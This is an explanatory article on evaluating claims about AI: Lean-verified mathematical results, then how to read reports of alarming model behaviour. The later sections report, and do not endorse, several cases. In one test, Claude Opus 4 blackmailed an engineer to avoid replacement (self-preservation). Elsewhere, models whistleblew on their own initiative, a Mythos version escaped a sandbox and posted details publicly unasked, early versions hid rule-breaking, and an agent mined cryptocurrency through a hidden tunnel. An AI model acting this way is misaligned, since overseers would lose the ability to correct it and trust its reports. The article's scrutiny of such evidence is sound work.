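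Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke up the next morning others had verified the result and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Nobody had to trust Anthropic or know how Fable had found the map. Alpöge had not yet said how he prompted the model, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. A proof of the conjecture has to cover every possible map, and one error can invalidate it, whereas a counterexample needs only one map that violates the conjecture. Several people had claimed to prove the conjecture true, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and each time others found a subtle error.

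Alpöge's second post, on August 23, was much harder to judge. He announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Roughly, this means that one can cut the sphere into pieces and label the points of each piece with three complex numbers (numbers that may involve the square root of −1) so that the labels fit together smoothly where pieces meet. Heinz Hopf asked in 1947 which spheres have such a structure. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled it out for spheres of four, eight, ten and more dimensions, leaving six as the only open case.

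The post came with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. A layman had nothing to plug in to check the claim, and on August 24 even a geometer could not say whether it was right.

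Philip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined the argument, and said he had done all the computations he needed to convince himself. Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, produced a formal proof of a version of the statement. A competitor's employee has no obvious reason to help Anthropic, so this confirmation is stronger evidence than one from Alpöge's own colleagues. Abouzaid said that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident of the statement, but that they had only begun to work out how it relates to Alpöge's paper. A theorem can be true even if its first written proof has gaps.

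The six-sphere case also shows that a literature search can mislead. An influential 1996 paper asserted that no such structure could exist, and mathematicians now think it was wrong. In August, a careful reader relying on the published record would have counted that paper against Alpöge.

### Did the model prove the famous statement?

People can mistake a correct result for a different one. For example, the
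 claim that "the jacobian conjecture is false" needs a qualification. Alpöge's map is a counterexample in three variables. It also gives a counterexample in every larger number of variables, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. But it does not settle the original two-variable version, which Ludwig Kraus stated in 1884 and which remains open.

The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer example. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians usually picture these zeros as lying on a line. The hypothesis matters because the zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

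In August 2026 Anthropic staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and instead tried to increase the share of the zeta function's zeros proved to be on the critical line. Mathematicians had reached 41.6%, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. Anthropic's blog post stated only this result. James Maynard of Oxford, an expert on prime numbers, called the post "remarkably restrained in avoiding overhyping". Many readers evidently still thought Claude had proved the hypothesis, so Scientific American, which interviewed Maynard, denied it in a headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

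The hypothesis says that *all* the zeros lie on the line, so a result for 67.2% of them is not two thirds of a proof, though the confusion is understandable. Even a result for 100% of the zeros would not prove the hypothesis, because some could still lie elsewhere. Similarly, the perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) make up a share of the whole numbers that shrinks towards zero, yet there are infinitely many of them. Maynard saw no way to prove the hypothesis with approaches of this kind. The magazine was right about the August paper, although Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November.

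Formal proof removes much of the doubt about whether a proof is correct, but the theorem in the code can still differ from the one announced. In a formal proof, someone writes both the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The kernel does not check that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A beginner might write this in Lean for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

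That slip does no damage, because Lean will reject any proof of a false statement. Accidentally adding a condition that no number can meet is more dangerous, because the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which can be a large job. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that human experts have checked, but lacks many that advanced mathematics needs. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. As of November 12, Xena's author had not met anyone who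 claimed to have checked all of them.

Sometimes the code does not cover the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers by one of its models, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. As Xena stressed, OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorems; it only published the code along with the papers. Still, in such a case, a post saying that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" will mislead most readers.

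The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all these tests. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he believed he had discovered a proof, working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), written for readers used to seeing a false proof every year, explains that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code. That was too much for anyone to read, but by the next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had certified the proof as correct. They had checked it against the four conditions that Xena had set out nine days earlier, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) describes how the proof met each one.

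| Condition | How the community checked it |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement says what the hypothesis says | The statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and no other | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a file that relies on Mathlib alone |
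| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Alpöge had a great advantage over Axiom. The hypothesis takes little code to state, and Mathlib already had the statement, so neither he nor Claude had to write it. Compiling was harder. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to check an earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran the code in a sandbox with no access to his files, because a program written by an AI could in theory delete them.

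Proof checkers can have bugs, and a bad enough bug would let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents had become very good at finding weaknesses in Lean's kernel, and de Moura published accounts of such bugs twice in August. Some people worried that an AI might look for a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this unasked when he wrote *Riemann con leche* (2026). The usual defence is to run several checkers, on the theory that they will not all share the same bug. Breitner went further and supervised the creation of a checker called con-leche, which has been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

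Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and a suspicious reader may not like using a Claude program to check a Claude theorem. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof behind con-leche, and the Riemann proof also passed checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own tests with one of these, nanoda, which went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error. He published his scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) so that anyone can repeat the work. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and it passed all six kernels that Rubinstein tried.

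The proof is therefore as certain as anything in mathematics, but people do not yet understand it well. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI models. The draft of November 22 was 265 pages long, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright, and it referred to the Lean code for those.

### How much did people contribute?

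"The model solved it" can describe anything from one prompt to weeks of coaching. In February 2026 OpenAI published its answers to First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians assembled to test AI. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* called the human supervision "limited" and described it. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems a person picked the best of a few attempts.

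Each of these steps gives the model information it did not have. For example, telling it to return to a promising strategy reveals which strategies are promising. OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as a proper evaluation, and the results are another reason for caution. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of the ten answers were likely correct, but that experts judged another answer wrong that OpenAI had been confident about.

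By the summer the accounts had changed. When Claude improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function, it directed 60 copies of itself and went through 650 ideas that failed. Anthropic said its staff did little more than encourage it, for example by telling it to "believe in itself". *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that, for most of the results OpenAI released in October, the company said it had given one prompt to one AI agent. These are the companies' own descriptions, and full transcripts would make them more convincing. For its October release, OpenAI published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

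Even when a model needs only a single prompt, a person has to pick the problem. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind. It suited a machine because the difficulty lay in searching a vast number of possible maps, and any success would be easy to recognise. An amateur who gave the same model a random famous conjecture might have got nowhere, and might not have noticed if the answer was nonsense. Buzzard told Roytburg that models tend to fill gaps in a long argument with plausible-sounding filler. Until recently, an expert had to catch this, but a computer can do it when the proof is formal, which removes one of the largest human contributions.

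### How many problems did the company try?

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which no one had made real progress for at least ten years. All ten solutions came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model solves one in ten of the problems it attempts, each solution costs about $20,000, including the failed attempts.

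On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had not released the proofs, so nobody outside the company could check the claim yet. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, asked mathematicians what they would want from a company in this position and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked labs to release significant results responsibly and to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

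OpenAI published the papers on October 6. The 722 manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers* (2026), so it reported solutions or progress on roughly 9% of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

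This 9% is not comparable with the 0.7% from Google DeepMind's study, so the two figures don't show that AI became 13 times better at open problems within the year. OpenAI counted progress as well as solutions, and it chose its own list of problems. In DeepMind's study, human experts evaluated the answers before anyone counted them, whereas most of the checking of OpenAI's papers began after the release.

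That checking soon turned up mistakes. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction on which two others depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions or update a citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Formalizing the faulty step would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs.

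Three papers out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not the collection's error rate, because the count covers only what somebody happened to find within a day, and mathematicians cannot read 722 research papers that quickly. Five weeks later, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically carried out the four checks on the papers with Lean code, though its author had no reason to expect failures. A reader who wants to rely on a paper without Lean code has to find a specialist who has read it.

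An outsider can avoid the problem of missing failures by choosing the questions before the models answer them. In Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, Bloom picked the problems and each is stated in Lean, so nobody can argue afterwards about whether a model proved the right thing. Every model gets the same fixed budget. Epoch AI also has a collection of other open problems, where it gives each model four tries at every problem and adds a solution to the main chart only once a mathematician has confirmed it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

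## Checking a report of alarming model behaviour

Anyone with free algebra software can check the map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, and it doesn't matter which model found it or how. A report that a model behaved badly is harder to check, because it describes an event inside a company's own computers. An outsider would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same tools to repeat the event. To judge it without repeating it, they would need the transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did. Companies usually publish extracts at most, and the version that misbehaved is often an early one that customers never get.

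Failing to reproduce a rare behaviour is weak evidence that the report was wrong, because models act differently from one run to the next. If a model does something alarming in 1% of runs, a tester who tries 300 times has a 5% chance of never seeing it. If the rate is one in a million, that chance is 99.9% even after 1,000 tries.

Readers mostly have to work from the description, and should look in it for answers to five questions:

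- Did it happen in a test or in real use?
- What had people told the model beforehand?
- What tools did it have?
- How often did it happen, and out of how many tries?
- Did somebody ask the model to do it?

The answers can change a story a great deal. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and the next day Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that the model often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic explained in the system card that the company in the test was fictional, as were the emails from which the model learned of the affair and its coming replacement, though the headline reads as if the engineer were real. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts, told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The testers didn't tell it to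 blackmail anyone, but they had removed every other way for it to avoid replacement.

Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. The figure is disturbing as a measure of what the model does when it has few other options, but it is useless as an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people in real offices, because every run used a scenario built to produce blackmail. When it could, Claude generally emailed pleas to the people in charge instead. Nolan's article explained the set-up and called the test "fictional and highly contrived", so only people who read just the headline were misled.

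It also matters which version of the model was tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic attributed the findings largely to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful system prompts, a flaw the company later mitigated. That explanation comes from the developer, but anyone repeating that "experts advised against releasing Claude Opus 4" should at least add that the experts tested an earlier version.

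### The post about Claude Opus 4

At 12:43 p.m. Eastern time on release day, Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, posted on X about what the model would do if it caught its user in serious wrongdoing. He soon deleted the post and published a narrower version with an explanation, but VentureBeat had already copied the original wording. The table compares both versions with the system card.

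| Detail | First post | System card | Replacement and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | "something egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial | Egregious wrongdoing by users | "something egregiously evil", such as marketing a drug on faked data |
| What Claude does | Contacts the press or regulators, or tries to lock the user out | Locks users out, or emails the media and law enforcement | Tries to use an email tool to report the user |
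| Tools | Command-line tools | Access to a command line | "unlimited access to tools" |
| Instructions | None mentioned | A system prompt such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" | "unusual but not super exotic", then "very unusual" |
| Test or real use | Not mentioned | Placed in test scenarios | Test environments only |

The first post described what triggered the behaviour and which tools the model had, which is more than many posts do. But it left out the model's instructions and the fact that this was a test, and its opening words, "If it thinks you're doing something", addressed every reader as the suspect.

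In the card's main example, Claude was working as an information assistant at a simulated drug company when it came across evidence of a plan to falsify safety data. It emailed two US health authorities, and copied the SEC's whistleblower address and a news organisation, before the simulated user could step in. Its system prompt included instructions to act boldly and "follow your conscience", even against routine procedures.

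VentureBeat collected replies that show how people understood the post. Ben Hyak, a cofounder of a company that monitors AI systems, took it to mean that Claude would "CALL THE POLICE", and vowed never to let the model near his computer. A cofounder of the AI developer Nous Research asked why anyone would use such a tool when models commonly mistake harmless requests, such as recipes for spicy mayo, for something dangerous. Restoring the conditions missing from the post answers most of Hyak's complaint, but not the concern about false alarms. Anthropic had warned in the card that Claude could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information and urged it to take initiative.

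Bowman said he had deleted the post because people were pulling it out of context. He also said the behaviour was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". That last claim was probably too strong. Anthropic had written in the card that subtler system prompts produced similar but somewhat less extreme actions. It also advised users to be careful with instructions of this kind, which suggests that some users could trigger the behaviour. A business that connects Claude to its email and tells it to show initiative meets most of the conditions without intending to.

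Both versions of the post left out how often it happened. Anthropic had used an automated classifier to search 414 test conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It flagged 58 conversations for Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. The flagged actions include more than whistleblowing, and another AI was probing for bad behaviour in these conversations, so ordinary users would see a far lower rate. Anthropic considered comparisons between models more informative than the absolute numbers, but the gap between 58 and 45 is small. If the conversations were independent, two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much almost one time in five. The better evidence for Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 does this "more readily" is that its actions were often more extreme.

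VentureBeat first called the behaviour a "feature", which implies that Anthropic had built it deliberately. The site then corrected this, explaining that the behaviour "was not intentionally designed per se", but a later sentence still referred to Anthropic's "stated policy and feature". BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025), published the next day, left the conditions out of its headline but included them in the text, and still used the word "feature", in quotation marks.

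The post was one of more than 30 in a thread about the system card, and most of the others drew little attention. An exception was the finding that two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other for long enough, drift into something like Eastern mysticism. Bowman and Fish later discussed this finding at length in *Claude Finds God*. Someone who read the thread from the top would have had a good deal of context, but people share single posts, so this one had to make sense on its own.

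Outsiders could test this claim because Opus 4 was on sale. They could not rerun Anthropic's tests exactly, but they could build their own. One benchmark, SnitchBench, gives models evidence of fraud and an email tool. Dubach writes in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* that Willison tried it on various models and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report the user. So the behaviour was real and Claude was not unusual in showing it, though readers would not have learned this from the furious replies.

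### The email in the park

In April 2026 the formal document came first, when Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose draft announcement had leaked in March. According to Anthropic, in one of the incidents it describes, a simulated user in a test told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox, a computer closed off from most of the internet, and to find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model escaped and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites. A footnote adds that the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

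Press coverage focused on the footnote. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opened with the footnote's sandwich anecdote and identified the man in it as Sam Bowman, whose deleted post had caused the controversy a year earlier.

Some retellings changed what had happened. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* reported that the model defied its security parameters and then bragged about it to the researcher, but the escape and the message were both part of the assignment. FoxxeLabs' *Sandbox Escape and Supply Chain Risks* said the model did all this "without explicit instruction to do so", which is false. In Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, the model is asked to help plan an event and emails the administration office of a real park to reserve space. This seems to be a new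 incident constructed from the footnote. The same article describes the sandbox escape correctly a few lines later.

Other accounts included the crucial fact that a simulated user had instructed the model to escape. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) mentioned it when telling the sandwich story, and so did Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, although its headline omits it.

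The episode is still concerning even though the model was told to escape, because it shows that the model could get out of a sandbox Anthropic had built to hold it. Without those instructions, the episode would also have shown a tendency to break out unprompted, which would be much worse. Another footnote, which was shared less widely than the one about the sandwich, says that the sandbox was separate from the machines running the model. It adds that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make it up) or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

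The model was instructed to escape and asked to send the email, but nobody asked it to post on public websites. Many retellings treated the posting as an afterthought. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue unconnected with any legal duty to report, handled it more carefully. *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the posting and explicitly excludes the escape and the email. The editors created the entry on July 30, almost four months after the card came out.

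Several incidents in the same part of the card arguably deserved more attention, because they happened while Anthropic's staff were using the model for real work. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped all of their colleagues' similar evaluations too, despite warnings to be careful. Another time it published an internal user's material on a public website against that user's wishes. Early versions also sometimes hid that they had broken a rule. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions in internal testing, and found no clear case in the final version. In total, it counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use.

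Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests had failed to show the danger because they are poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. This is probably the most important statement in that part of the card for anyone who relies on a developer's tests.

### A finding that went unnoticed for two months

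Alarming behaviour can also be reported in a paper that is mostly about other things. On December 31, 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba uploaded *Let It Flow*, a paper about ROME, an AI agent for programming tasks. Most of the paper covers software, training data and scores, but in a subsection on the composition of safety data, the researchers describe how Alibaba's cloud firewall raised an alarm early one morning about traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an intruder or a misconfiguration. When the alarms kept recurring, they compared the times with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with periods when an AI agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and graphics processors meant for training a model were mining cryptocurrency. None of the agent's tasks had required either.

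The passage was not widely noticed until early March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted it on X. He called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report", according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Axios had published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) the day before. Neither outlet got an immediate reply from Alibaba or the researchers.

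The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that includes the entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The entry also dates from the press coverage and is not independent confirmation. Its summary is AI-generated, and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident mentions a wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit has nothing to do with ROME, but Axios had mentioned it in the same article as ROME.

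The researchers give poor answers to the five questions. They say that nobody had asked for the behaviour and that the agent could run code. They also say the violations recurred "intermittently" over multiple runs, but they give no count and do not reproduce the prompts or the logs. It isn't certain which model was responsible. The researchers mention reinforcement learning, the stage in which they trained ROME by rewarding success. But the passage is in a part of the paper about producing training data, and they had other models, including Claude, generate much of that data.

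The cause is equally uncertain. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which could fit several explanations. The Block took it to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more money and computing would help with its tasks, but the paper never states that motive. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* was more careful and said that nobody knew where the trigger to mine came from. On the forum LessWrong, sfv, in *sfv's shortform*, wondered whether the model had been trying to escape, and another commenter replied that the agent might instead have installed a malicious software package. A hidden connection into Alibaba's cloud would be useful to an outside attacker but of little use to an agent already running there. The researchers' main evidence, that the agent's own commands set off the traffic, is also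 consistent with a malicious package, and an outsider can't rule that out without the logs.

### Whether publicity punishes candour

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, feared that the backlash over Opus 4 would lead other companies to disclose less. This fear has some basis, since one person who replied to Bowman, quoted in VentureBeat's article, said such statements made them root a bit more for OpenAI. If most models report fraud when given an email tool, as Willison found, a customer who left Anthropic over this would probably have got the same behaviour from a competitor, but without the warning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, made a similar point about the whole system card, arguing that Anthropic reports so many insane behaviours because it does the research that finds them.

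The evidence that such reactions have made companies disclose less is weaker. Goldman's examples of secrecy are OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card and Google's late, thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both came before Bowman's post, so the reaction to it can't have caused them. Anthropic, which was criticised most harshly, later published the Mythos incidents and the admission about its own tests. But Anthropic is only one company, and it advertises its openness. Outsiders wouldn't know if a competitor had seen the criticism and left an embarrassing result out of its own card.

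Bad publicity may do a lab little harm. Landymore wrote that the Mythos announcement could be responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver", since a model too dangerous to release also sounds like a very good model. This suspicion is hard to check, but it gives readers another reason to look for the test conditions before considering how alarming the description sounds.

On the other side, Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that the people who need this information are a small minority trying to keep track of the field. If so, companies could publish careful documents for specialists and skip the viral posts. But in the ROME case, specialists had the paper for more than two months before a post on X brought the passage to wide attention. Publicity also reaches people who would never open a system card. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s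 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, used the release to urge policymakers to think about losing control of AI as well as misuse by hackers.

The case for publicity looks stronger, although the company that discloses suffers most of the harm. Much of the damage in May 2025 came from omitting a condition that Willison included in one sentence, when he wrote that Claude would snitch on users "if you tell it to 'take initiative' and then behave atrociously". He didn't mention the tools involved, but he made clear that Claude wouldn't call the police over an ordinary request.

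## Comparing a post with the system card

Bowman's first post left out the conditions that were in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Most claims about a released model have a matching passage in the company's formal documents, and finding it takes more patience than technical skill. The main risk is picking the wrong document, because a company may describe the same ability several times, on different dates and for different model versions.

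### Finding the matching document

| What the post is about | Where to look | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| A model that customers can use | The system card for that model | Exact version, name of the test, tools, number of tries |
| A model that only staff use | The company's latest risk report | The date up to which the report covers models |
| The company's research speed or its safeguards | The risk report and any outside review of it | What the company measured, and over which months |
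| A test by an outside group | The group's own write-up and the system card | Which version the group tested, and what the company removed |

A model that only staff use may have no public name. Anthropic called one such model "Model 2" in its August 2026 risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Since system cards come with releases, a search for Model 2's card would find nothing, but the missing card would not be evidence against a post about the model.

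Even the people who ran a test sometimes forget to name the model version. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato replied to a reader on METR's behalf, confirming that the version was gpt-5-thinking and agreeing that METR should have specified this. OpenAI's system card was clearer about the version. Comparing dates also helps. METR lists its evaluations by date, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 26, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026), so a reader can see whether a write-up came before or after a post.

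### One post, line by line

In early November 2026, Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, posted on X about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes and summarises the post. McCandlish was responding to an assessment that METR published on November 5 after several weeks inside the company. Because his post is about the company's research rather than one model, the main documents to compare it with are METR's assessment and Anthropic's August risk report.

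| What McCandlish wrote | Counterpart in the formal record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is speeding up our research" | In August, Anthropic reported significantly faster research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | They agree, but the post has no number |
| "it's hard to say exactly how much" | METR estimated about twice the earlier rate of progress, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times | They agree that it is uncertain, but the post omits the estimate |
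| The redactions made METR's work harder to check | METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative | The post is milder |
| The details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster | Anthropic gave METR much the same reason | METR recorded the reason without endorsing it |

Every line of the post is accurate, but someone who read only the post would not learn that the best outside estimate was a doubling. They might also assume that "how much" has a single answer, when by November several numbers were circulating that measured different things.

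| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up, as of September |
| About 1.7 times | Anthropic, in a system card for a Haiku model | Growth in benchmark scores compared with the earlier trend |
| About 1.9 times | METR | The same growth, including newer unreleased models |
| About 2 times | Most of the METR team | Overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks |
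| About 12 times | Anthropic staff, in Slack polls | How much faster they felt at their own work |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the two system-card figures alongside METR's. The figure of 12 looks like an outlier. Brinsa reports that staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. But one person's speed-up can be far larger than their organisation's, as with Dogan's hour at Google.

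Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how far apart the two might be at Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose better algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace. For progress as a whole to double, algorithms have to improve *a* times as fast as before, where

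*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *a* = 1 + 1/*s*.

If algorithms account for half of normal progress, *a* is 3, and if they account for two thirds, it is 2.5. These values match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power, a lab needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because the easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

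Ten is close to the 12 in the polls, but this may be a coincidence. If labour counted for only a third in the model and experiments made up the rest, the lab would need *a*³ times as much labour, or 8 to 27 times. Cotra calls her number very uncertain.

### How METR reached its estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of a lab's internal progress. METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

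The main measurement they could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

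Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased internal models make that argument hard to maintain. An outsider who carefully compared every system card could therefore have reached a different conclusion from METR's without making a mistake.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. Researchers at Anthropic gave other explanations, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

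Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published version. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also redacted parts of its GPT-5 evaluation a year earlier, but Sato wrote that none of those cuts affected the conclusions.

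The published numbers are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so the estimate of "about two" depends on evidence that readers can't see. It still deserves more weight than the company's own figure, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions.

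### What Anthropic's risk reports contain and leave out

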